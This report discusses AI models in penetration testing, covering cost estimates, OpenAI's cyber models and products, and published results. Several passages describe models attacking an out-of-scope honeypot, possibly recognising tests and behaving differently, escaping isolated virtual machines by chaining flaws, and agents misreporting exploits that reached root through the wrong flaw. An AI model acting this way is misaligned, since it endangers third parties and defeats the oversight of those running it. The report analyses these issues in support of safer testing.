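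Testers normally have a person approve risky steps. According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% of organizations use AI for reports and 44% for scanning, but only 9% use autonomous agents. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* describes a September survey by the testing company Cobalt in which 98% of testers used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a longer attack without supervision. Pogorelec reported that none of the 11 regulated providers that answered CREST's question let AI carry out tests by itself.

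Requiring approval is a drawback in red teaming, where the client wants to know how quickly its defenders notice an intruder. An agent that waits 20 minutes for a consultant's approval gives the defenders 20 minutes they would not have in a real attack. CREST's study recommended recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions. Larkfield's test doesn't measure its defenders' speed, so the wait does little harm.

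The website copy's settings may differ from those of the live site, so a weakness may exist in only one of them. The consultants therefore plan to confirm the most serious findings by hand on the live site, at an agreed time and with test accounts.

### Reviewing the code and permissions

Before the model reads anything, a consultant asks Larkfield who should be able to open which documents. Patients may open their own, receptionists may open those of patients at their clinic, and Larkfield's support staff may open none. The model needs these rules because the code shows only what the program allows, which may differ from what Larkfield intended.

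The agent then searches the website's code for pages that don't enforce these rules. This is the slow authorization testing that Happe and Cito's interviewees described. In the cloud account, the agent traces which programs can read which files.

The agent finds that the website can read every clinic's documents, which is reasonable by itself because the website serves all 300 clinics. But it also finds a page that checks whether a user is a receptionist without checking which clinic the receptionist works for. Together, these could let an employee of one clinic open the medical forms of patients at another. A scanner that examined the code and the cloud settings separately would be less likely to connect the two.

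By the end of the review, the agent has produced 60 candidate findings. Some describe the same mistake on different pages, and others depend on a page that no outsider can reach. In *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*, Robert Tanase, a product manager at Pentest-Tools.com, said models do well at the start of a test and in the final report but tend to hallucinate in between, at stages like this one. His company, which sells an AI testing product, surveyed 158 practitioners. Of those who generate findings with AI, 87.8% said the findings need significant manual checking.

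### What it costs to check 60 findings

The costs depend on these assumptions: the agent reads 40 million tokens and writes 4 million, it produces 60 candidate findings, a consultant needs 45 minutes to check each one, and the consultancy values that time at $250 an hour. At AWS's listed August price for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the input costs 40 × $13.75 = $550 and the output costs 4 × $82.50 = $330.

Checking all 60 findings takes the consultant 45 hours. If the agent supplied better evidence, so that each check took only 15 minutes, the total would fall to 15 hours.

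| | 45 minutes per finding | 15 minutes per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $880 | $880 |
| Consultant's hours | 45 | 15 |
| Consultant's time | $11,250 | $3,750 |
| Total | $12,130 | $4,630 |

In the first case, the model accounts for only about 7% of the total cost, so a cheaper model would save little. AWS charges less for input it has already stored from earlier steps. If three quarters of the input were stored this way, the bill would fall by about $337, enough to pay for roughly 80 minutes of the consultant's time.

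False alarms are much more expensive. Each one costs $187.50 to check at the slower pace, and if an agent produced 120 candidates, checking them would take 90 hours. Even half of that, 45 hours, is more than a normal working week, so checking the model's findings could use up all the time planned for a short penetration test.

Better evidence would let the consultant repeat a result without reconstructing it. For the clinic documents, the agent could record the test account it used, the request it sent, the website's response and the line of code that lacks the check. It could also describe how it tried to disprove the result, for instance by making the same request from an account that should be able to open the document.

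The agent would need more tokens to do this, but the model's bill could rise from $880 to $8,380 before it canceled out the saving from faster checks. A hurried consultant might approve a false finding because the account of it is detailed and well written, so the consultant should use the 15 minutes to repeat the attack as well as read about it.

These figures don't show that a model makes testing cheaper. They leave out the contract, the setup, the report and the retest, and they include no comparison with a consultant working alone, who might investigate fewer suspected weaknesses but choose them better. They also don't account for the cost of a weakness that the model misses. If faster checks free 30 hours, the consultancy can lower its price or use the time to test things the agent handled poorly. Larkfield would notice a lower price sooner, but the extra testing would probably improve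 its security more.

### From the report to the retest

Suppose 12 of the 60 findings are real. The consultant ranks them by the harm they could do to Larkfield. This requires knowledge of the business, as three of the findings show.

| Finding | Possible harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A receptionist can open documents from other clinics | Larkfield exposes medical forms and may lose the clinics' trust | First |
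| A patient can cancel other people's appointments | Clinics lose a day's work, but Larkfield can restore the bookings from a backup | Second |
| An error message reveals a software version | An attacker saves a little time | Last |

A model could draft this ranking, but the draft might not account for Larkfield's hourly backups or its largest client's threat to leave if there is another privacy failure. Without the backups, the appointments might rank first. The consultant asks Larkfield about details like these and explains the ranking in the report.

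For the first finding, the model proposes a patch that makes the page check the receptionist's clinic before it sends a document. The consultant also recommends changing the cloud account so that the website can fetch documents only for the logged-in user's clinic. The patch closes the known hole, and the cloud change would limit the damage if a developer forgot the same check on another page.

Larkfield's developers review both changes before installing them. They notice that some receptionists work at two clinics and that the proposed patch would lock them out of one. The model's analysis of the code was correct, but its patch relied on the consultant's list, which assigned each receptionist to only one clinic. The developers correct the patch, test it with a two-clinic account and install it a week later.

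The consultant then repeats the original attack with the same test account, and it fails. Because the patch might block only the exact request in the report, the consultant also tries variations on it, has the agent look for other pages with the same mistake, and confirms that receptionists can still open the documents they need. TrustedSec also plans for retests to feed into its other services, so it might use the original attack to write a detection rule that warns Larkfield if someone tries it again.

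If OpenAI has released a stronger model since the first test, the consultant should still repeat the original steps before running a new search. The new model may find weaknesses that the old one missed, and Larkfield needs to tell those apart from failed repairs.

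## November 2026: a stronger model, and OpenAI's own testing product

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, four weeks after TrustedSec joined the network. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training in finding vulnerabilities, proving that an attacker could exploit them and developing fixes. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, also presented it as better at staying within the scope of a test. OpenAI has begun to offer a product that runs penetration tests itself, which puts the company in the same business as some of the network's members.

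### Who has the model

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* that a few Daybreak Red customers were already trying GPT-6 Cyber in September. At the release, OpenAI gave it to selected Red customers and planned to include the rest within weeks. Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber* lists Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Perplexity and Mozilla among the first users. OpenAI's announcement on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), adds Calif, a security firm that also works on OpenAI's open-source projects. Neither list includes NCC Group, SpecterOps or TrustedSec, but both lists give only examples, so these three firms may have had the model too.

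According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an organization approved for Red still needs separate approval for this model. By default, OpenAI accepts connections only from internet addresses the customer has registered, so a consultant working at a client's office would probably have to connect through the consultancy's own network.

In early December, OpenAI announced that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber through Red, though it had apparently not announced that every Red customer had the model. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model in eight months, and the company was already preparing to release a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber. This pace is awkward for a firm like TrustedSec, which promised to evaluate each workflow before using it widely. To do this seriously, it would have to repeat its evaluations for each new model.

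The new model costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList. The Larkfield test, with 40 million tokens in and 4 million out, would cost $1,200, compared with $800 for GPT-5.6-Cyber at OpenAI's own prices. If each false alarm costs $187.50 to check, producing three fewer would cover the difference. The new model also accepts inputs of up to 922,000 tokens, more than three times the limit for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so testers can give it much more of a large program at once.

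### What the scores and the "Critical" rating mean

| Test | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws into working attacks (ExploitGym) | 32.1% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Finding weaknesses in websites | Not given | 32% | 40.3% |
| Staying in scope without safety instructions | 94.49% | Not given | 99.93% |

GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it came from, already scored 10.3 points higher than that predecessor, so most of the gain probably came from general progress and less from the security training.

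The website test is closer to what consultancies sell. Its score is recall, the share of weaknesses that the model found, and GPT-6 Cyber missed about six in ten. If those misses were random, running the model twice would find about 64% of the weaknesses (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). But a model that overlooks a flaw because it doesn't understand the application will probably overlook it again. A consultancy still couldn't tell a client that a website is safe because GPT-6 Cyber found nothing. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, and the published score comes with no figure for human testers, who miss things too.

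OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" in cybersecurity, the same rating it gives GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating as it applies to Astra. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can, without human direction, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. The rating reflects how dangerous a model could be and determines how strictly OpenAI guards it, but does not measure how thoroughly the model tests a website or how well it explains a finding.

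*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Because red teams have to stay hidden, progress in finding flaws may help them less than it helps ordinary penetration testers. GPT-6 Cyber may do better than Astra at evasion, but Irregular's results don't cover it.

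Some of OpenAI's new safeguards could also hinder consultancies. The company blocks certain high-risk activity, particularly against infrastructure such as power plants and water systems. Dragos, an industrial security firm, tested Red models in a mock power plant. With almost no instructions, the model separated the plant's industrial equipment from its ordinary computers and found two unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays, which help cut the power when something goes wrong. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards. A consultancy hired to test a real power plant would need to find out in advance which steps OpenAI blocks even when the owner has approved them.

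### Why scope matters as much as skill

A penetration tester who misses a weakness has done an incomplete job, but one who attacks the wrong company's server may have broken the law, because the client can authorize attacks only on systems it controls. The consultancy could also lose its insurance cover and its reputation. A more skilled model will do more damage when it picks the wrong target, because its attacks succeed more often.

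OpenAI measured this with a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. A honeypot is a decoy that tempts an attacker, and here it was a vulnerable service outside the model's assigned scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the decoy in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions, it never attacked the decoy.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. A test needs roughly 1,400 runs, with one failure, to produce a failure rate of 0.07%. If OpenAI also made 1,400 runs with the safety instructions and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.2%, by a common statistical rule. That would be low enough for many purposes, but a consultancy that runs thousands of agents would still want network rules that block a wrong connection.

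A harder problem is that the model may recognize the test. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on cybersecurity, acknowledged at a press briefing that this remains a concern, according to Enter.co. A test environment can be recognizable from signs such as invented company names or a vulnerable service that is suspiciously easy to reach. If the model leaves the decoy alone because it spotted these signs, the score shows how it behaves when it suspects a test. It might behave differently in a client's network, where the signs are missing.

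The model's training adds to this doubt. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, the same incident on which OpenAI based the honeypot test. The model may have learned to respect boundaries in general or only to handle this situation. A consultancy could find out more by setting a different trap, such as letting the model discover a help page at the client's web address that actually runs on another company's server.

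Penetration tests can also cause the opposite confusion. Larkfield gave its testers a copy of the website filled with made-up patients, which looks much like an exercise. If the agent later works on the live site, it might assume that nothing there is real either and take less care. The consultancy could check the agent's behavior without an artificial test by recording every connection that the network rules block during paid work. A rising count would be a warning that the agent was trying to leave the scope.

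### Daybreak Red Team and Defense Factory

In September, Forlini reported that OpenAI was planning a security product to go with GPT-6 Cyber. The product would help customers automate their work and patch flaws, and it would let OpenAI see more of how they used its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* describes two offerings that fit that plan.

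The first, Daybreak Red Team, tests web applications and is available through an early-access program. It is separate from the Daybreak Red access level and isn't red teaming in the usual sense. Several coordinated agents read the application's source code and other information about it, investigate possible attack paths and confirm the weaknesses they find. They can also check reports from code scanners or outside researchers. Once developers have written a patch, the agents test whether it stops the attack. OpenAI runs the tests in isolated environments and uses a review step called Guardian to control which applications and addresses the agents can reach.

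Defense Factory's agents take findings from Red Team or from a company's existing security tools, trace each one through the code and propose a patch. The company's engineers review and test the patch before accepting it. Customers with access to the preview connect Defense Factory to their code on GitHub. They can scan all of the code or selected folders, schedule repeat scans and have the agents examine each proposed change before it becomes part of the program.

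OpenAI first built a Defense Factory for its own systems. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, it began as an emergency effort in which more than 250 people worked through more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The agents then took over more of the routine work, with these results:

| What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|
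| Findings that duplicated other findings | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced in running software | 19.5% |
| False positives remaining after that check | 0.81% |
| Assignments that the chosen team accepted | 90.6% |
| Fixes that OpenAI later reversed | 0.53% |

The second and third rows are relevant to the cost of a penetration test. At OpenAI's rate, agents would reproduce about 12 of Larkfield's 60 candidate findings. Checking only those would take a consultant 9 hours instead of 45 and cost $2,250 instead of $11,250.

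A consultancy would struggle to save that much. To reproduce a flaw, the agents need a working copy of the software with all the services it depends on. OpenAI found that setting up these copies held back its validation work, even though it owned the code and employed the people who wrote it. It started with services it could run repeatedly and worked through missing components one by one. A consultancy has to repeat the setup for each client. If that took 36 hours of a consultant's time, it would use up the entire saving.

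The consultancy also couldn't discard the other 48 findings. Some might be real flaws that the agents couldn't reproduce because part of the copy was missing. OpenAI learned to separate those cases from findings that had failed a proper test, but it did not report how many there were of each.

### Compared with a consultancy's test

Together, the two products cover most stages of an ordinary web application test, but they leave some work at each stage to people.

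| Stage | What OpenAI's products do | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the scope | Keep agents within set boundaries | Confirming who owns each system and deciding which risks to accept |
| Reconnaissance | Read the source code and information about the application | Finding forgotten websites and machines that the code doesn't mention |
| Discovery | Look for attack paths in the application | Testing office networks, buildings and employees |
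| Validation | Confirm that an attack works | Judging how much harm it would do to the business |
| Report | Supply evidence to help set priorities | Explaining the risks to managers and answering for the conclusions |
| Repair | Propose a patch | Reviewing, approving and installing it |
| Retest | Check that the patch blocks the attack | Checking that the live system has the patch and still works for its users |

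Larkfield's main weakness is a page that doesn't check which clinic a receptionist works for. Red Team might well find it, provided someone had given it Larkfield's rules, and could also test a patch against the original attack. But someone at Larkfield would still have to know that some receptionists work at two clinics and that the largest client might leave after another privacy failure.

The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's own experience. In internal follow-up checks, OpenAI found that some patches had been added to the code but had not reached every machine running it. Developers could therefore mark a flaw as fixed while an attacker could still use it. OpenAI expanded its checks on live systems but still had people decide whether to reopen an issue, because delays in installing patches could trigger false warnings.

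Neither product, as described, offers red teaming against an organization's defenders, purple teaming or help after a break-in. A company may also need a report from an outside tester to satisfy its customers or a regulator. If it runs OpenAI's agents on its own website, its customers may not accept that as an independent test.

### OpenAI as a competitor to its members

OpenAI now competes with some of the firms it supplies, at least in web application testing. Consultancies routinely do this testing, and OpenAI can offer part of it without paying a member. It has also made selling security products to large organizations a priority. Forlini reports that Dali Rajic, who became chief revenue officer in August, leads that effort. Even OpenAI's August post about partners ended by directing interested buyers to their security provider or OpenAI's own sales team.

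OpenAI competes with the consultancies that buy GPT-6 Cyber, while also setting the price they pay and deciding when they get it. It could use a new model in its own product months before some members have access. There is no sign that OpenAI has delayed a member's access to gain a commercial advantage, but its admission criteria are private, so a rejected firm would have difficulty telling whether it was turned down for safety or commercial reasons.

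Clients can also do more of the work themselves. JPMorgan Chase uses OpenAI's security models through AWS for its own red teaming and penetration testing, according to OpenAI, and the bank's security team decides what to change. OpenAI is funding up to $25 million in AWS credits for essential services, enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each. A large bank can hire experts to operate the models, but a small water company might still need a consultancy to use its credits well.

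The threat is weaker for members that sell security products. Defense Factory takes in findings from existing tools, and OpenAI's diagram of the system includes the products of Tenable, a network member. Tenable can keep selling its scanner while OpenAI sells the repair work that follows. A consultancy that mainly sells week-long website tests is more exposed, because Red Team covers the same part of the process. OpenAI may not care much whether it sells to a consultancy or to the consultancy's former client, if Pollard was right in May that it mainly wants to sell subscriptions and tokens.

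The argument for the consultancies is that automation will take over routine testing and leave people with the judgment, the red teaming and the responsibility when something goes wrong. The website scores support this for now, since a model that misses six in ten weaknesses leaves many for people to find. But that support could weaken quickly, as GPT-6 Cyber's score was already 8.3 points above Astra's. Accountability may remain an advantage for longer, because a client can hold a consultancy to its contract, question the person who signed the report and complain to CREST if the firm is a member.

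Testing companies are betting on this second outcome. NetSPI and Synack, which both sell penetration testing, merged in September and promoted the combination of human experts and AI. The merger is evidence of what testing companies think clients will pay for, but it doesn't show that clients agree, and companies also merge to cut costs when they expect prices to fall. If AI makes routine tests cheaper, a larger firm could spread the cost of its software over more clients, while a small consultancy would need a specialty that AI agents can't yet match.

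### Outside testers for OpenAI itself

In early November, OpenAI raised the rewards in its bug bounty program, which pays independent researchers for reporting flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that typical rewards for findings of medium severity or above rose more than fourfold, based on the midpoint of each range. OpenAI pays extra for good reports because a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the flaw and write a fix. At about the same time, OpenAI arranged for the security company Cathedral to test its AI infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

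On 6 November, OpenAI announced an agreement with Hacktron, a security firm that had already reported flaws through the bounty program. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) treats the agreement as separate from the work with Cathedral. Hacktron's researchers get broader access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak Red and work with OpenAI's engineers, mainly on the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, argues that success in security will depend more on combining human creativity with AI than on having the largest team. That view is convenient for a small firm that sells the combination, but OpenAI hired Hacktron despite having the models and its own security staff.

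But OpenAI is an unusual client because it has a lot of money and attracts capable attackers. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of whether a company like Larkfield would pay for outside experts once it could run Red Team. The agreement is better evidence of which work remains difficult. When two companies connect their systems, each usually understands only its own side, and a flaw may appear only when the systems exchange data. OpenAI can let Hacktron attack its side, but even with a stronger model, Hacktron would still need the other company's consent to attack the other side.

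## What the results so far show

The network's consultancies sell tests of their clients' systems, but most of the published results for OpenAI's cyber models come from open-source software. Outsiders can check those results more easily than a confidential client report. Open-source software is also easier to test, because a researcher with a private copy of the code doesn't have to keep a business running during the test or work out who owns a server.

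### What members have reported

SpecterOps made the strongest claim about performance. In OpenAI's August launch post, Jared Atkinson said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of "intermittent effort". He also said it reasoned more accurately about what limits a real exploit.

Atkinson did not describe the task, say how many cases there were or explain how SpecterOps checked the outcome. "Intermittent" could also mean very little work, since an hour twice a week for three weeks is only six hours. He compared the model with earlier models, not with SpecterOps's staff, so the statement doesn't show that a consultant would have needed weeks. It also concerned specialist vulnerability research, which differs from testing a client's network to a deadline.

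Palo Alto Networks' 36% figure comes from customers' systems, but it describes the kind of problems its Unit 42 team found and doesn't measure how many the team missed.

The security firm Trail of Bits gave a fuller account of a similar gain in speed. Its engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable flaws in zlib, a widely used compression library, without telling it how. The model chose fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. In under a day, it built several versions of the library that report memory errors, collected sample inputs from existing tests, and wrote programs to attack a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) estimates that one of the firm's fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks to do the same work. The estimate comes from people who know the work well, but no expert built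 the same setup for comparison.

### Patch the Planet

The zlib work was part of Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits and OpenAI started in June to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on a project's code with OpenAI's models, sorts the findings and writes patches. The project's maintainers decide which patches to accept. One maintainer said the work began with a conversation about scope and past security reviews. The arrangement is similar to a short consulting job, except that the client doesn't pay and the engineer mostly works on source code instead of live systems.

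The counts have grown quickly since August, when OpenAI reported 858 issues. The newer figures come from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, a page the firm keeps updating.

| | August 2026 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 41 | 72 |
| Issues reported | 858 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 263 (31% of issues) | 679 (33% of issues) |
| Patches accepted | 143 (54% of patches) | 472 (70% of patches) |
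| Issues with an accepted patch | 17% | 23% |

The 23% doesn't measure how often the model was right, because Trail of Bits' *Issues found* defines the total as "potential bugs reported" and includes reports that someone closed during triage. Some of the 1,376 issues without a patch will therefore never need one, but the firm doesn't say how many. The total may also contain duplicates. Two entries for Scapy, a tool for analyzing network traffic, use almost the same words to describe how a short value in one type of message stops a recording.

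Even so, the backlog of unpatched issues has more than doubled since August, when it stood at 595. Trail of Bits wrote after the first week that finding bugs had become the easy part, and that the advantage now lay in confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers will accept.

Trail of Bits lists 679 patches, 472 accepted and 207 open, and shows none as rejected. Either maintainers have rejected none or the firm removes rejected patches from the count. The open patches aren't necessarily bad, and many are probably waiting for someone to read them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the cURL project, expected the growing number of good reports to make maintainers' overload worse. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that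 maintainers now face an influx of genuine findings.

Maintainers may also prefer to write the fix themselves. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a library for web programs, the maintainers wrote and installed all eight fixes within hours. The reports were correct and useful, but a patch from Trail of Bits would have gone unused.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produce many false positives. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. Neither company has published how many findings the engineers rejected, which a consultancy would need to know to estimate its own checking costs.

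Trail of Bits did explain how to reduce those costs. The models rated everything as critical without guidance, but giving them a project's written security rules helped a great deal. The documentation for PyCA, a group of cryptography projects, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. A consultancy could ask its client for similar rules before the test starts, much as Larkfield's consultant asked who should be able to open which documents.

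The maintainers' comments are favorable, though Trail of Bits chose which ones to publish. One maintainer had commissioned a security audit the year before and received many reports from people running AI tools, yet Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Developers may have introduced some of them after the audit. Still, the maintainer rated Patch the Planet's reports higher than any of the many others from that year.

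### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

OpenAI's largest project was a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and all Android phones. AI agents built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws and wrote a patch for each one, according to OpenAI's research post, which is quoted at length in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Each exploit gave an ordinary user's account root access, which is full control of the machine. News reports disagreed about the result. The Vanguard USA cited CyberScoop for exploits of 948 vulnerabilities and TechCrunch for patches covering 948 "potential issues", but the working exploits show that the flaws were more than potential.

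OpenAI ran the search in mid-October with the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Search that code | 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours |
| Trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Attack a standard desktop system | 1,169 exploits that gave root access |
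| Group exploits that used the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

The model cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. This excludes the cost of the security researchers who reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sent anything to the maintainers. If each review took eight hours at $250 an hour, 948 reviews would cost about $1.9 million, more than the model.

The review was necessary because the agents claimed 200 successful exploits in an early run, but the researchers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. In a paid test, this mistake could lead a client to repair the wrong flaw. A consultant who repeated the original attack at the retest would probably notice that it still worked, but one who only checked that the patch was in place would miss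 the mistake.

A finding that agents can't reproduce may still be real. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model accounted for only about 3% of the project's findings left over after the reproduction step.

Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Of the rest, Linux developers had already fixed 61 by the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis, and people were reporting and discussing the other 299 in public. The cost per previously unknown flaw was therefore about $2,060.

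The Vanguard USA also repeated a CyberScoop report that the owners had been told of all the vulnerabilities and had patched them. OpenAI described slower progress, saying it had written all the patches but was still sending them out, starting with the most serious flaws. ETV Bharat put the number of critical findings OpenAI had disclosed at 304. On 8 November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

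The project's clearest comparison is between models. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same system, so the newer model exploited more than five times as many. That is strong evidence of progress at this task, but the task suits an AI agent unusually well. The agents had all the source code, could crash any number of virtual machines, and could tell whether an attack had worked by checking for root access. The flaw in Larkfield's website had no such simple test, because someone first had to explain which clinic's documents a receptionist may open.

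### Firefox and OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity, so the severity rating doesn't depend on OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI supplied evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches, and Mozilla has released many of the fixes. The model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than earlier reports suggested. A consultancy could use that ability to reassess the known weaknesses on a client's list.

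Firefox was a difficult target. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said in comments published by Help Net Security that several generations of leading AI models had already helped harden the browser. Earlier models and many human experts had missed the flaws that remained. OpenAI has not published how many reports Mozilla rejected or rated as minor, so readers can't tell from the 81 how often the model was wrong.

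OpenAI ran something closer to a penetration test on its own infrastructure, including the systems it uses to train models. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions. Similarly, in Trail of Bits' work, GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine three times, the last time by chaining three previously unknown flaws it had found on its own. These escapes matter to consultancies because a virtual machine is a common way to keep an agent within the scope of a test.

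### Public agencies in Europe

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, used several leading AI models to review 27 software projects, including OpenAI models accessed through Daybreak. OpenAI reports that maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues they found and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84.

This is a better check than a company's own count because the maintainers know the code and gain nothing from a high score. But OpenAI doesn't say how many issues the maintainers never assessed. If the reviewers reported 100 issues, the maintainers confirmed at least 84% of them. If they reported 400, the maintainers confirmed only 21% and left 312 unassessed. Maintainers may also have started with the clearest reports, which would make the 95% too high for the rest. The figure also combines results from all the models,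 so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's performed.

CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, used OpenAI's models in a way closer to a consultancy's work. It found six flaws in RouterOS, the software that runs MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the work, tested the findings on real systems and verified how much harm each flaw could do, while the model sped up the analysis and explored possible weaknesses. After MikroTik released fixes, CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

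The Polish team completed every stage from suspecting a flaw to retesting, and people made the important decisions throughout. OpenAI's account has no figure for the time the model saved. It also doesn't separate flaws the model suggested from flaws the researchers already suspected.

### AI agents against professional testers

None of these projects compared the models with people doing the same job. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test the network for at least ten hours, and counted at most ten hours of each person's work. They also ran six existing AI agents on the network, along with ARTEMIS, their own agent system, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and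 a separate step checks their findings.

Each real finding earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, plus points for technical complexity. The complexity score depended on how difficult the weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). It was D + E if the tester exploited the weakness and D − 0.2E if the tester only verified it. A critical flaw with D = 4 and E = 5 would earn 17 points with an exploit and 11 without one.

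| Tester | Real findings | Share of reports that were real | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third-best human | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
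| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It also came second on severity alone, so its high rank isn't explained by the researchers' decision to deliberately reward complexity more than an ordinary penetration test would. The best human had an advantage too, having studied the network from outside before the official start.

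The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Their comparison uses a version that cost about $18 an hour, but that one used GPT-5 and came seventh. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes pay for the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them.

GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, so the software around a model can greatly affect its performance. Two members of the Daybreak Defense Network could therefore get very different results from the same OpenAI model.

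The agents and the humans also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface and reported less serious faults instead. It also reported successful logins with default passwords when the website had sent it back to the login page. Every human missed a flaw in an old server whose page modern browsers refused to open. ARTEMIS found it because it worked from the command line, where the browser restriction didn't apply.

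In a follow-up, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed but humans had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognizing a promising weakness than carrying out the attack. This supports the consultancies' plan to have experts direct the models, although the hints came from people who already knew the answers.

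The study has several limits. Real tests usually last one or two weeks, and the university's IT staff knew about this one and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. OpenAI partly funded the work through an unrestricted gift. The models tested are also old for late 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the simulated 32-step network attack in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model in the study, did so in two. A current agent would probably score higher on the study's network.

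### The same consultants, with and without the models

Lin and colleagues compared agents against people, but the network's consultancies sell the work of people who use agents. OpenAI and the network's members have not published a comparison of the same consultants working with and without the models, which would be needed to tell whether the models improve their work.

Comparing two different groups of consultants would need many participants, because testers vary so much. In the university study, each person made between 3 and 13 real findings. If one group of five happened to include the two best testers, their results could easily hide the effect of a model.

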